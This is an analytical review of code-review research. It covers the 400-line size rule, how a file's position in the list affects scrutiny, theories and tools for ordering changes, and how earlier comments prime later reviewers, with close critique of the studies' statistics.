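According to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* (2009), a blog post that goes through the full chapter on the study, the defect figures come from a random sample of 300 reviews because the records in the tool's database weren't reliable enough. The study counted as a "defect" any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, which is much broader than a bug. Reviewers found no defects in 61% of the sampled reviews.

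The post also quotes the study's statement that reviewers found defects at a constant hourly rate, whatever the size of the review. This suggests a simpler reason for the falling density. Suppose a reviewer finds 15 defects an hour and spends half an hour on every change. The density will be about 38 defects per thousand lines for a 200-line change and 9 for an 800-line change. The reviewer is working equally well on both, but spends less time per line on the larger one. However, Baum and colleagues saw a lower hourly rate in their larger changes, and summaries of the Cisco data disagree about whether the rate was constant. *Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs* (2020) describes the hourly rate as falling above 300 lines.

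The rule usually comes with a time limit of 60 to 90 minutes, and the two limits partly depend on each other. AgileConnection's summary says that if people should review no more than 400 lines, at no more than 400 lines an hour, they should stop after an hour. This doesn't follow, because 400 lines take an hour only at the maximum speed, and anyone who reads more carefully needs longer. *Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs* instead derives the 400-line limit from the time limit and the Cisco data.

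Independent support for the time limit comes from the inspection experiments by Dunsmore and colleagues. *Making Software* (Oram and Wilson, 2010) includes a graph based on that work, in which reviewers find about one defect every ten minutes until progress drops suddenly at around an hour. The drop may be due to fatigue, or to the students having already found the easy defects in code that contained a fixed number. In the later experiment with 69 students, the average inspection lasted between 72 and 82 minutes, depending on the technique, so the graph may level off towards 90 minutes partly because some students had finished. These students also read only about 100 lines an hour, so a one-hour limit at their speed would mean a size limit of about 100 lines rather than 400.

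The experiment by Baum and colleagues is a rough check on the threshold, since one of the two larger changes was near the bottom of the 200-to-400-line range and the other was above the top. Participants found 35% of the defects in each. They went through change A at more than 1,200 displayed lines an hour, although according to AgileConnection's summary, a reviewer faster than 1,000 probably isn't looking at the code at all. Comparing two changes with different bugs cannot disprove a threshold, but the results show no sign of one. The difficulty of the code may matter as much as its length.

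Later writers have often made the rule sound firmer than it is. *Modern Code Review*, an online textbook, calls it the "400-Line Rule" and lists it among "rigid numerical limits" to human comprehension. It reports that in one large set of pull requests, 66% to 75% of all detected defects were in those of 200 to 400 lines, but this could be because much of the code was in pull requests of that size. The textbook acknowledges that 50 lines of parallel processing can take more effort than 400 lines of a well-documented interface. *We 3.5x’d Our Pull Requests with AI* uses the Cisco threshold to argue that a team's reviews have become less thorough, after its median pull request grew from 66 to 210 lines. That growth was measured, but the threshold gives very little indication of how many more bugs the team's reviewers now miss.

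Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, is more flexible. It advises keeping changes under 500 lines including tests, because large changes tire reviewers and take longer to re-read after each round of comments. But it accepts that 200 lines of production code with 600 lines of repetitive tests might be fine. This flexibility is sensible because nobody has established a precise limit.

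*Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) found that smaller pull requests were neither accepted nor merged sooner, which weakens another common argument for small changes. A strict size limit can also make delocalized defects harder to find. If a limit had split the jEdit change, the call to columnMoved might have been in one pull request and the method in another, and a reviewer would have had to remember the order of the arguments from one review to the next.

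## How a file's place in the list affects its scrutiny

Reviewers who put less effort into each part of a large change may also spread that effort unevenly. The position effect is reviewers' tendency to pay less attention to files shown later in a change than to files shown earlier. A reviewer who works down an alphabetical list of files reads the code in an order that has little to do with its logic.

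### Where reviewers start

A file's place in the list can affect its scrutiny only if reviewers follow the list, at least loosely. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, logged 292 reviews at a company with about 20 developers. In 156 of them (53%), the reviewer started with the first file in the list. The median review covered 11.5 files. In a review of that size, a reviewer who chose at random would start with the first file about one time in twelve.

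After that, the reviewers followed the list less closely. Only 37% of their 8,254 moves between files went to the next file in the list, and in 55% of the reviews they also opened files that weren't part of the change. Their tool was part of a programming environment, where links and search make it easy to jump between files. People who review in a browser may follow the list more closely. In a survey by Baum and colleagues, 23 of 106 users of web-based tools reported always continuing with the next change in the list, compared with 1 of 24 people whose tool was built into their programming environment.

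The order of comments shows a similar pattern. In 44.6% of the 23,241 pull requests in *Not One to Rule Them All*, the reviewer went back up the list at least once to comment. But even these reviewers seem to have used the list as a guide when they commented on many files. Among those who commented on ten files, 49% began with a file other than the first, whereas a random order would give about 90%. Among those who commented on three files, the figure was 77%, close to chance. Comments are an imperfect record of reading order, because a reviewer may read everything in order and then comment in a different order.

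Some reviewers don't follow the list, so a file's position in it isn't always its position in the reading order. Any effect of the list is an average over reviewers who followed it and those who didn't, so the effect on those who followed it is probably larger than the average.

### Fewer comments further down

Fregnan and colleagues first looked for the position effect in 219,476 GitHub pull requests, concentrating on those with two to ten files. Files further down the list had fewer comments (correlation -0.203). To check for other explanations, they built a statistical model that accounted for the number of lines added and deleted, the number of people commenting, and whether the file was a test, since test files get fewer comments and tend to come late in the alphabet.

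The model has two parts, one for whether a file gets any comments and one for how many it gets. It divides a file's position by the number of files in the pull request, so one unit is roughly the distance from the top of the list to the bottom. The coefficient for getting any comments is -0.343, which means the odds are about 29% lower at the bottom than at the top (e^-0.343 ≈ 0.71). The coefficient for the number of comments corresponds to a decrease of about 17% over the same distance.

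Other analyses agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) fitted a different model to the same data and found 16% fewer comments with each successive file. At that rate, the fifth file would get half as many comments as the first, a steeper decline than the coefficients of Fregnan and colleagues imply. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2023) studied 9,475 reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a commercial programming environment, and found a weaker correlation of -0.121.

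Early files may get more comments simply because reviewers point out the first instance of a problem and ask the author to fix the rest. Fregnan and colleagues read a random sample of 100 pull requests and found such comments in only eight. The files themselves may also differ, which is harder to rule out. Project conventions determine file names, and the code that needs most discussion may often be in folders that come early in the alphabet. Bagirov and colleagues found that the alphabetical list put files with comments slightly nearer the top than a shuffled list would, and they interpreted this as a bias towards early files. Their interpretation assumes that a file's name is unrelated to how much discussion its contents need.

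### The same bug at the top and at the bottom

An experiment can test the effect of position by moving the same file. Fregnan and colleagues swapped the first and last of their five files for about half of the 106 participants, and renamed the two faulty files so that the list was alphabetical in both versions. All five files were short, between 44 and 63 lines, and neither faulty file called the other, so participants could understand one without remembering the other.

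The corner-case bug was in a method that calculates customer discounts. Its documentation specifies a 10% discount for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code checks for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 get none. The missing-break bug was in a calculation of shipping costs by country. The branch for the UK lacks a "break" statement, so the program continues into the default branch and doubles the cost.

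| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both bugs combined | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

The difference was statistically significant for the corner-case bug (p = 0.011) but not for the missing break (p = 0.346). Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this is because the bugs take different amounts of effort to find. A reviewer has to compare the code with its documentation to find the corner-case bug, while many programmers look for a missing break out of habit. One participant who found the missing break described checking every such block of code after making the mistake themselves.

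This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish that position matters for one bug and not the other. The 95% intervals, calculated from the counts, run from a drop of about 6 percentage points to a drop of 43 for the corner-case bug, and from a drop of 28 points to a rise of 10 for the missing break. They overlap so much that the true effect could be the same for both. Bacchelli (2022), one of the researchers, said in a talk about the experiment that the two groups were equally likely to find the missing break, but the experiment was too small to show that.

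Of the 50 participants who found exactly one of the two bugs, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. If position made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. Shape of Code also analysed the two bugs together and found that position mattered about as much as three years of Java experience, and that which bug it was made no significant difference. Putting a file first improves the chances of finding a bug in it. But Shape of Code's model explained almost none of the variation in who found which bug, so position is a poor predictor of whether a particular reviewer will find one.

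### What "64% lower odds" means

The experiment's best-known figure, a 64% reduction in odds, applies to the corner-case bug. With the file first, 34 people found the bug and 22 missed it, so the odds of finding it were 34 / 22 = 1.55. With the file last, they were 18 / 32 = 0.56, which is 64% lower. The probability of finding the bug fell from 61% to 36%, a drop of 25 percentage points and a relative drop of 41%.

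Later accounts often get this wrong. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Breaking the Alphabet*, repeat the "64% more likely" version and also describe developers as 64% less likely to detect defects in the last file. The two contradict each other, because 64% less likely in the last file would mean almost three times as likely in the first. In his talk, Bacchelli described the group that saw the file first as 175% more likely to find the bug. That figure comes from inverting the odds ratio to get 2.75 and reading the result as a ratio of probabilities. The group was actually 69% more likely to find it. Even the original paper at one point applies the 64% to defects in general, although it holds for only one of the two bugs.

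### Time on screen and what participants believed

On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09 minutes, about 29% less. The difference was significant in both groups, so it doesn't depend on which bug came first. But some of the extra time may have little to do with careful checking, because the first file is on screen while people get used to the tool and work out what the change is for, and it stays there if they pause before starting.

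After the review, the researchers showed participants both bugs and asked whether position had affected their ability to find them. For the corner-case bug, 72.6% said no, as did 76.4% for the missing break. Fregnan and colleagues see a mismatch between what developers believe and what influences them, but most of these participants may have been right about themselves. If moving a file to the top never makes its bug harder to find, a rise in detection from 36% to 61% means that position changes the outcome for about one person in four. The rest would have found or missed the bug in either position. The answers do suggest that reviewers can't easily notice the effect, since each saw the files in only one order.

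### Bugs that come to light later

In *Does Order Matter?*, from September 2026, Rahman and colleagues examined whether a file's position matters in ordinary projects, which an experiment with five short files cannot show. They used 330,343 merged pull requests from 182 projects to estimate how often a file had a "latent bug", a bug that gets past review and surfaces later. The rate rose from 56.7% for files in position 1 to 61.5% for files in position 30.

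Project histories don't record which bugs a reviewer missed, so Rahman and colleagues inferred them. They followed each file from one pull request to the next that changed it. If the later one changed the file in a commit whose message contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "crash", they assumed that the earlier review had missed a bug. Two evaluators checked a sample of 384 commits and agreed with more than 96% of the labels. This is good evidence that the commits were bug fixes, but not that reviewers could have found the bugs in the earlier pull request. For example, if one pull request changes the file that contains columnMoved and the next fixes a five-year-old crash elsewhere in that file, the crash counts as a bug that the first pull request's reviewer missed.

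Rahman and colleagues calculated the overall rate of 57.49% only for files that a later pull request changed again. They left out files that were not changed again, which are more likely to be sound, so the rate doesn't mean that reviewers miss bugs in more than half of all files. They also tested whether the rate at each position was above 50%, but there is no reason to expect a rate of 50%.

Files with a latent bug were only slightly further down the list, with an average position of 8.95 against 8.58 for the others. In the researchers' rank test, a randomly chosen file with a latent bug was further down its list than a randomly chosen file without one about 51% of the time. With 756,814 files, even a difference this small is statistically significant.

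The difference between 56.7% and 61.5% may not be an effect of position. Every pull request has a file in position 1, but only those with at least 30 files have one in position 30, so the comparison is partly between pull requests in general and very large ones. In pull requests with more than 20 files, the average rate across all positions was above 59%. A fairer test would compare the first and last files in pull requests of the same size. Rahman and colleagues came closer to this by grouping files by relative position, and found only a weak association (Cramér's V of 0.062, on a scale from 0 to 1).

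Test files could also produce the pattern without any missed bugs. They usually come after production code alphabetically, and developers who fix a bug often add a test for it. Under the rule, that test file would then count as having had a latent bug. Rahman and colleagues repeated their analysis with program code only, but they selected it by file extension, which doesn't separate tests from production code. They also didn't account for how complex each file was or how often it changed, and they describe their result only as an association.

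The rate was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, but only 35.1% for those with exactly ten. Rahman and colleagues interpret the dip as a sign that medium-sized changes balance context and load well. Such a large drop at a single size could also come from something unrelated to reviewers, such as automated changes in one project.

### Comments spread thinner in larger changes

The same researchers found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of any given file getting a comment by 8.7%. This is an effect of the pull request's size rather than a file's position, so it applies to the first file as much as to the last. Ten extra files would lower the odds by about 60%.

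The share of files that get comments can fall as changes grow even if reviewers read every line with equal care. A reviewer who always comments on two files covers 40% of the files in a 5-file change but only 10% in a 20-file change. The IntelliJ IDEA reviews averaged 14.82 changed files, of which only 1.71 had comments. Large changes also tend to contain more renamed or generated code, which needs little discussion. *Not One to Rule Them All* also describes a falling share of files with comments as pull requests grow, but its sample only included reviews with comments on at least two files. The share was therefore 100% for two-file pull requests and almost certain to fall for larger ones.

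Comments are also a poor sign that a file is safe. Rahman and colleagues found that files with a latent bug had 17% higher odds of having received a comment than other files in pull requests of the same size. They call this an "attention-effectiveness gap". The most likely reason is that difficult code attracts both comments and bugs, so the result doesn't show that commenting fails to prevent defects.

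### Why later files might get less attention

Fregnan and colleagues suggest two psychological causes. The first is attention decrement, a tendency to pay less attention to later items in a sequence and so remember them less well. Psychologists have used it to explain why people remember best what they see first. It fits the shorter time that later files spend on screen and what some developers reported in the survey by Rahman and colleagues. One wrote, "By the time I reach the bottom, I'm tired". But the term mostly describes the pattern and doesn't explain why attention should fade within five short files.

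A second suggested explanation is that reviewers use up their working memory on the first files and have too little left for the last. This is less convincing, because people can let go of what they were remembering when they move on to unrelated code. The two faulty files were unrelated, and finding the corner-case bug required comparing a comment with code a few lines below it. Long concentration may well tire reviewers, but fatigue is different from a full memory. In the working-memory experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, the decline in second large reviews was limited to bugs visible in one place, which also suggests that depleted memory is not the cause.

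Reviewers may also stop early. Few participants in the experiment can have stopped before reaching the last file, because it was on screen for six minutes on average. They also don't seem to have stopped looking once they had found a bug. Of the 60 people who found the bug in the first file, 26 (43%) also found the one in the last file, compared with 16 of the 46 (35%) who missed the first. Better reviewers are more likely to find both bugs, which could hide some early stopping, but there is no sign that it was common.

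Stopping early is more plausible at work, where a reviewer who has found serious problems in the first three files may send the change back and leave the rest for the next round. If reviewers caught up on those files later, the decline in comments down the list should be weaker over the whole review process than in the first version of the change. Fregnan and colleagues found a stronger correlation for the whole process (-0.203) than for the first version (-0.152), so later rounds don't seem to have made up for the files neglected at first.

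The experiment also can't show whether being last is a disadvantage or being first is an advantage, because the middle three files had no bugs. If the same bug were tested in each of the five positions, a steady decline in detection would suggest fading attention, while a drop after the first file would suggest that people are most careful when they begin.

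## Choosing the order in which a change is read

A review tool has to list files in some order, so it can't remove the position effect, but it can change which files benefit from it. A better order could put the files that most need attention first, or it could keep related code together to make it easier to understand. These aims can conflict, because the riskiest file may make little sense until the reviewer has read a less risky one.

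### Six principles

In 2017, Baum and colleagues proposed a theory about the second aim. They printed the parts of real changes on separate sheets of paper, shuffled them, and asked 12 developers to sort them into the best order for review while thinking aloud. They then showed each developer a different order and asked why theirs was better. They derived six principles from these interviews, research on reading and a survey of 201 reviewers. The counts below differ because respondents could skip questions.

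| Principle | Support in the survey |
|---|---|
| Put related change parts as close together as possible | 102 of 123 preferred an order that did this |
| Give information before the reviewer needs it | 111 of 130 rated "called method first" among the best orders |
| If these two conflict, keep related parts together | 82 of the 108 with a preference agreed |
| Treat closely related parts as one chunk when ordering the rest | 35 of 50 agreed in one question, 38 of 50 in another |
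| Ideally, show closely related parts on the screen at the same time | Individual comments only |
| Use rules that the reviewer can understand, and make the groups visible | 112 of 130 rated an order without a sensible rule among the worst |

Change parts can be related in many ways. One may call a method that another defines, as in the jEdit change, or use a variable that another declares. Two parts may also be in the same class hierarchy, pass data to each other or look alike. Similar parts belong together because a reviewer who sees them side by side can spot inconsistencies between them.

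The second principle has the least direct support. Many of the interviewed developers wanted to read the calling code first and then the method it calls, while survey respondents tended to favour reading the method first. The survey question may have encouraged that answer, because it described one method with four callers, and knowing that method helps in reading all four. Baum and colleagues concluded that there is probably no universal rule about direction.

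The developers also disagreed about where to start. Some wanted to begin with something easy or a natural entry point, such as the user interface, while others wanted to begin with the most important code or whatever seemed out of place. Baum and colleagues left importance out of their theory and suggested removing clearly unimportant parts from the review instead.

All of this is evidence about which orders developers think are good. The survey questions were also abstract, with methods named after colours and no code to read. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed, without testing, that the orders developers prefer are largely the ones that work.

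### When one order is better than another

To make the theory testable, Baum and colleagues defined when one reading order is better than another. They call a complete sequence of change parts a tour. The definition starts from groups, each made up of a core part and all the parts related to it in the same way, such as a method and its changed callers. A tour matches a group if the group's members come directly after one another. The matched group then counts as a single part, which can form larger groups with its neighbours.

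If M(t) is the set of groups that tour t matches, then t₁ is at least as good as t₂ in either of two cases:

- M(t₁) contains everything in M(t₂) and something more.
- M(t₁) and M(t₂) are the same, and the order inside each group is rated at least as highly in t₁ as in t₂.

The ratings reflect preferences about direction, such as putting a declaration before its use, and can differ between reviewers. The theory predicts that a better tour never reduces review effectiveness or efficiency and sometimes increases efficiency.

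The smallest useful example has three parts, where a and b are similar and c is unrelated to either. Four of the six possible tours keep a and b together: (a, b, c), (b, a, c), (c, a, b) and (c, b, a). The other two, (a, c, b) and (b, c, a), put c between them. Each of the first four is better than either of the last two.

The theory doesn't rank (a, b, c) above or below (c, a, b). Baum and colleagues call the two orders incomparable in their later experiment, although the 2017 formula scores them equally, which would imply exactly equal efficiency. The position effect suggests their efficiency differs, because a reviewer is probably more likely to find a bug in c when c comes first.

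The formula cannot rank two tours against each other when each keeps together a group that the other splits. It also ignores distance, so one unrelated part in the middle of a group counts the same as ten. This rule comes from the survey, in which 85 of 113 respondents gave a low rating to a tour with one unrelated part in between, and 82 did so for a tour with two.

### Ordering a five-file change by hand

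Suppose an online shop adds expiry dates to its discount codes. DiscountCode declares a new field for the date, which is empty for codes that never expire. DiscountRules gets a method, isValid, that compares the expiry date with today's date. CheckoutPage and a test file both call isValid. The change to the fifth file corrects a spelling mistake in an email footer.

| Position | Alphabetical order | Order by relatedness |
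|---|---|---|
| 1 | checkout/DiscountRules.java | model/DiscountCode.java |
| 2 | mail/Footer.java | checkout/DiscountRules.java |
| 3 | model/DiscountCode.java | tests/DiscountRulesTest.java |
| 4 | tests/DiscountRulesTest.java | web/CheckoutPage.java |
| 5 | web/CheckoutPage.java | mail/Footer.java |

One group is the field's declaration and the method that uses it, and the other is isValid and its two callers. DiscountRules belongs to both, so it goes in the middle, after the declaration and before the callers. The footer can go at either end. This order is better than alphabetical order by the definition above, because it matches both groups and alphabetical order matches neither.

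Suppose isValid crashes when the date is empty. In alphabetical order, the reviewer reads the comparison first and will probably assume that every code has a date. Two files later, after reading about an email footer, they learn that the date can be empty, and they have to remember the comparison or go back to it. In the other order, they already know about empty dates when they reach the comparison.

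A reviewer who prefers to start from the user interface could read CheckoutPage, the test, DiscountRules and DiscountCode in that order. This also keeps both groups together, so it is better than alphabetical order, which separates related files here because of the folder names. If the project kept all its discount code in one folder, the alphabetical list would put the four related files next to each other.

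### The best order against the worst

Baum and colleagues tested the theory in the experiment where they measured working memory. They identified the relations in the two larger jEdit changes, mostly by hand. They then used software to find a best and a worst order for each change, once keeping each file intact and once mixing parts of different files. Each participant saw the two changes in different kinds of order. The table shows how many defects participants found per hour.

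| Comparison (theoretically better order first) | People | Medians | Means | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst, files intact | 18 | 8.7 and 5.5 | 9.1 and 6.3 | 0.11 |
| Best against worst, files mixed | 18 | 9.4 and 7.0 | 9.4 and 9.8 | 1.00 |
| Worst with files intact against worst with files mixed | 14 | 11.9 and 12.1 | 11.4 and 11.8 | 0.67 |

The difference in the first comparison could easily have arisen by chance, though it looks promising. According to the researchers' statistical model, reviewers using the better order could have found anywhere from 0.7 fewer defects an hour to 5.5 more. The second comparison supports the theory if medians are compared but contradicts it if means are. The third shows practically no difference, although under the theory the order with intact files should be better.

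The theory also implies that a good order helps people with a low memory span the most. Among the 11 such people in the first comparison, the medians were 10.1 and 5.3, a larger gap than in the whole group. But this subgroup is tiny, and the pattern did not appear in the other two comparisons.

The experiment had low power, meaning a poor chance of detecting a real effect of moderate size. Baum and colleagues had calculated from simulations that they needed at least 60 people, and planned to analyse them all together. Only 50 finished, and problems with the data forced them to analyse the three groups separately. The results are therefore weak evidence for or against the theory.

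Of the 37 people who dropped out during the larger reviews, 23 (62%) were looking at a worst order. Roughly two thirds of the reviews used a worst order, because both orders in the third comparison were worst ones, so this share doesn't suggest that bad orders drove people away. The drop-outs did leave the three groups uneven. In the warm-up review, before anyone saw a manipulated order, the groups' averages ranged from 13.9 to 17.2 defects an hour, so comparing numbers between rows of the table is misleading. The most scrambled order has the highest median, but this is probably due more to the 14 people in that group than to the order.

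Participants did notice the disorder. When asked which of their two large changes had the more complicated structure, 26 chose the one in the worse order and 13 chose the other. One called a badly ordered change "pure code chaos". They were more evenly divided about which change they had understood better, with 22 choosing the one in the better order and 18 the other.

Even a clear result would not have shown how much reviewers gain from replacing an alphabetical list. The worst orders were deliberately bad, whereas alphabetical order often keeps some related files together, so replacing it probably helps less than replacing a worst order.

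### Orders that reviewers choose for themselves

If reviewers already reorder changes consistently, tools could use the same order. *Not One to Rule Them All* looks for such patterns in the 10,377 reviews, a little under half of its sample, in which the comments did not follow alphabetical order. In 20.6% of these, reviewers commented on files in order from the most changed lines to the fewest. In another 17.6%, they followed the files' similarity to the pull request's title and description, as measured by a language model. Among the non-alphabetical reviews of changes to both tests and production code, 29% had all comments on tests before those on production code.

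These percentages are weak evidence of what reviewers intended, because *Not One to Rule Them All* does not calculate how often the orders would match by chance. Of the 2,134 reviews that went from largest to smallest, 1,788 had comments on only two files. With two files, the main alternative to alphabetical order is the reverse, which would put the larger file first about half the time even if reviewers ignored size, but the actual share was 38%. Reviewers who went back and forth between the files couldn't match any order, which may explain why the share is below half, but these figures show no sign that reviewers seek out large files. Matches became very rare as the number of files with comments grew.

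Reviewers who departed from alphabetical order commented on 42.1% of the files, compared with 39.0% for those who followed it. The researchers suggest that tools should encourage such departures. But a reviewer who comments on more files has more chances to depart from the order, so the higher coverage may explain the departures.

### Putting files that need attention first

The simplest way to put important files at the top is to sort by size. Bagirov and colleagues compared this with alphabetical order by checking where each would have placed the files that received comments in their IntelliJ IDEA reviews. The average reciprocal rank of the first commented file (1 if it is first, 1/2 if second, and so on) was 0.538 for alphabetical order and 0.560 for sorting by size. The share of commented files among the first ten was practically the same for both.

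Ordering by size helped more with files in Kotlin, one of the project's two main languages, where the average rose from 0.448 to 0.538. For Java files it rose only from 0.534 to 0.544. Bagirov and colleagues point out that the true benefit could be larger, because reviewers had seen the files alphabetically and may have commented more on the early ones. But large edits also offer more lines to comment on, so they would attract comments even if they were no riskier. Files that reviewers had missed in the first round perhaps most need a better position, but ordering by size did little for them. Their average was 0.370, against 0.364 for alphabetical order.

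In *An Empirical Study on Code Review Activity Prediction and Its Impact*, Olewicki, Habchi and Adams (2024) went further and showed reviewers the files in a new order. They trained models to predict which files would need comments or revisions, using the text of the change and information about the review process. According to *Not One to Rule Them All*, 29 expert reviewers made 23% more comments when the files most likely to need attention came first. Their precision in picking out these files rose by 13%, and their recall (the share of such files they picked out) by 8%.

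This is better evidence than replaying old reviews, because people worked with the new order. But more comments may not mean more bugs found. Ordering files by prediction can also do harm, because files that the model wrongly ranks low come later and get less attention.

### What developers say about alphabetical order

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 1,355 developers, most of them very experienced, for *Breaking the Alphabet*. Of the 1,069 who gave an opinion on alphabetical order, 10.2% considered it optimal, 53.9% did not, and 35.9% were neutral. Developers who follow the alphabetical list and those who don't gave almost the same answers. But "optimal" is a high standard, and many respondents who didn't object to the order valued its predictability, because they know where to find a file and the list looks the same in other tools.

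Two other figures from the survey are easy to misread. Rahman and colleagues write in the abstract, and again in *Does Order Matter?*, that 57.6% of developers report more context switching and fatigue. In the detailed results, however, 57.6% is the share who use an order other than alphabetical. The abstract also says that 63.9% are concerned about missing bugs, but the question was whether file order had ever affected their ability to detect bugs. Most of this group answered "maybe", and only about 8% of all respondents answered "yes".

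Some reviewers said they write a remark and then find that a later file makes it irrelevant. Others said they struggle to check whether the tests cover a change when the two are far apart in the list. About 41% said they reorder files in their heads or with another tool, and one described keeping the next three to six files of their own order in mind. Keeping track of the order this way takes up working memory that they could use for the code.

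In the survey, 489 respondents wanted files sorted by dependency, 452 wanted them grouped by module and 405 wanted the most critical changes first. Only 20 mentioned change size, the order that Bagirov and colleagues tested, and 3 mentioned an order chosen by AI. The questionnaire may have listed the popular options and left respondents to write in the others, which would help explain the large gap between 405 and 20. The preference for ordering by dependency or module agrees with the grouping principle, but this is again evidence only of what developers want, and it comes from people who chose to answer a survey about file order.

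### Tools that follow the calls

Attempts to automate the ordering began soon after the theory. Baum and colleagues built their software for comparing tours into a review tool, and Fregnan (2018) worked on the problem in a master's thesis, *Automatic Ordering of Code Changes for Review*, with Baum and Bacchelli as mentors. Several other tools show the calls between methods in a sidebar or diagram but don't reorder the list of files.

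*CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) replaces the list of files with sequences of function calls. The tool starts a sequence at each changed function that no other changed function calls. It then follows the calls, showing each function above the ones it calls, whichever files they come from. In the discount example, CheckoutPage and the test would each start a sequence, and isValid would appear in both. The sequences with the most changed lines come first. Within a sequence, the tool puts callers first, contrary to what most people in the survey by Baum and colleagues preferred.

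To see how often this could help, Gyawali and colleagues analysed 7,490 pull requests from popular Python projects. In the median pull request, calls connected only 30% of the changed functions to another changed function. In about 40% of pull requests, they connected more than half. The researchers also read 15 well-connected pull requests and found 110 calls where, in one researcher's judgement, a reviewer had to read the called function to understand the caller. In 58 of these calls, the two functions were in different files. Ordering functions by calls could help reviewers see many delocalized defects, but it offers little for the typical change, in which most of the changed functions aren't connected by calls.

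Seven developers then reviewed one pull request with CG-Diff and another on GitHub. The tool helped them orient themselves and move between related functions with less searching and scrolling. But they found it disorienting to see the same function several times, and changes outside functions, such as imports and global variables, were easier to overlook. The study examined navigation, so it provides no evidence on whether people find more bugs this way.

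A good order might make reviewers less careful. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment in which knowledgeable readers learned more from a less coherent text, presumably because they had to think harder, and they warn that an ideal tour could make reviewers passive. The risk seems greater if a language model writes the tour and gives a reason for each step. These reasons would help reviewers understand the order, as the sixth principle requires, but could also persuade them that the code works as described. A useful test would compare such a tour with an alphabetical list, using defects seeded both in code the tour emphasises and in code it covers only briefly.

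## What earlier review comments do to the next reviewer

A reviewer who opens a change usually sees the comments others have already left on it. A comment about one kind of bug may lead the next reviewer to look for more bugs of that kind and overlook others. If the first comment on the jEdit change pointed out a faulty range check, the next reviewer might examine every range and never compare the order of the arguments. Scientific journals often have referees write their reports independently for a similar reason. But the comment about the range check could also help, because the jEdit change contains a second faulty range check.

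### A comment about one bug

Spadini and colleagues tested for both effects. Each of their 85 participants reviewed one of two short Java patches. Each patch contained two seeded bugs of one type and one of another. About half of the participants saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type. The others saw no comments. The researchers counted how many participants found the other bug of that type and how many found the bug of the different type.

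In one patch, the comment was about a method that would crash if it received a null value, Java's marker for a missing object. The researchers chose this bug because reviewers rarely look for it, assuming that the calling code has already checked for null. In the other patch, the comment was about a corner case in which the code returned a wrong result, a kind of bug reviewers normally look for.

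| Comment shown | Bug still to find | Found with the comment | Found without it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null value | Second null bug | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | 12.19 (2.19 to 67.94) |
| Null value | Wrong-result bug | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 0.43 (0.09 to 2.00) |
| Corner case | Second corner-case bug | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 1.77 (0.54 to 5.81) |
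| Corner case | Null bug | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 0.81 (0.25 to 2.64) |

Only the large effect in the top row is statistically significant. When the researchers adjusted for experience, tiredness and other characteristics, the odds ratio rose to about 38, probably because they fitted about ten variables to data from 38 people.

Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise overlook. Participants who missed the second null bug when they had not seen the comment said, for example, that they had concentrated on the logic or that they generally assume inputs are valid. If so, a comment about a corner case adds little because reviewers already look for corner cases.

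The explanation is plausible, but it depends on comparing two patches that also contain different code. A rough test of whether the two comments had different effects, calculated from the odds ratios, gives a p-value of about 0.07. The participants' own impressions are also inconclusive. Half of the ten people who found the second corner-case bug after seeing the comment said the comment had influenced them extremely, but judging by the group without a comment, about seven of the ten would have found the bug anyway.

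### What the comment may have cost

The researchers also conclude that comments don't distract reviewers from other bugs, but the evidence for this is much weaker. In both patches, people who had seen a comment were less likely to find the bug of the other type. Spadini and colleagues argue that with more participants this effect might become significant but would still be negligible. That is hard to reconcile with the gap of 16 percentage points in the patch that had the null comment. The 95% interval for that gap, calculated from the counts, runs from a drop of 43 points to a rise of 11.

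Combining the patches doesn't make the estimate much more precise. With a comment, 27 of 43 people (63%) found the bug of the other type, compared with 30 of 42 (71%) without one, and the interval still runs from a drop of about 29 points to a rise of 11. An experiment would need roughly 120 reviewers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 16 points, and this one had about 20 per group in each patch.

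Some participants who missed the null bug in the corner-case patch said they had been too focused on algorithmic bugs. The researchers were looking for this kind of distraction, but many of these participants may have focused on algorithms even without an earlier comment, since people who saw no comment missed the bug nearly as often as those who saw one (36% against 41%).

Even if the 16-point gap is real, the null comment helped overall. Participants who saw it found an average of 1.29 of the two remaining bugs, compared with 0.94 for those who didn't. But the experimenters had made sure there was a second null bug to find. In an ordinary change, the bug a colleague points out may be the only one of its kind, in which case any distraction the comment causes has no matching benefit.

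Later writers have sometimes reported the opposite of what the researchers concluded. Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024), in *Towards debiasing code review support*, cite the experiment as showing that reviewers show availability bias when they review code. About 70% of the participants did show signs of this bias, but they did so in the separate test with flashing words. Even that figure is doubtful, because no comparison group saw other words and T is a common letter in English.

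### Anchoring on a verdict

The experiment tested priming, so it is poor evidence for the popular claim that reviewers anchor on earlier comments. The comments pointed out a bug and gave no verdict on the patch. Spadini and colleagues mention anchoring as a possible explanation for some participants' remarks, but add that they know of no study of it in code review.

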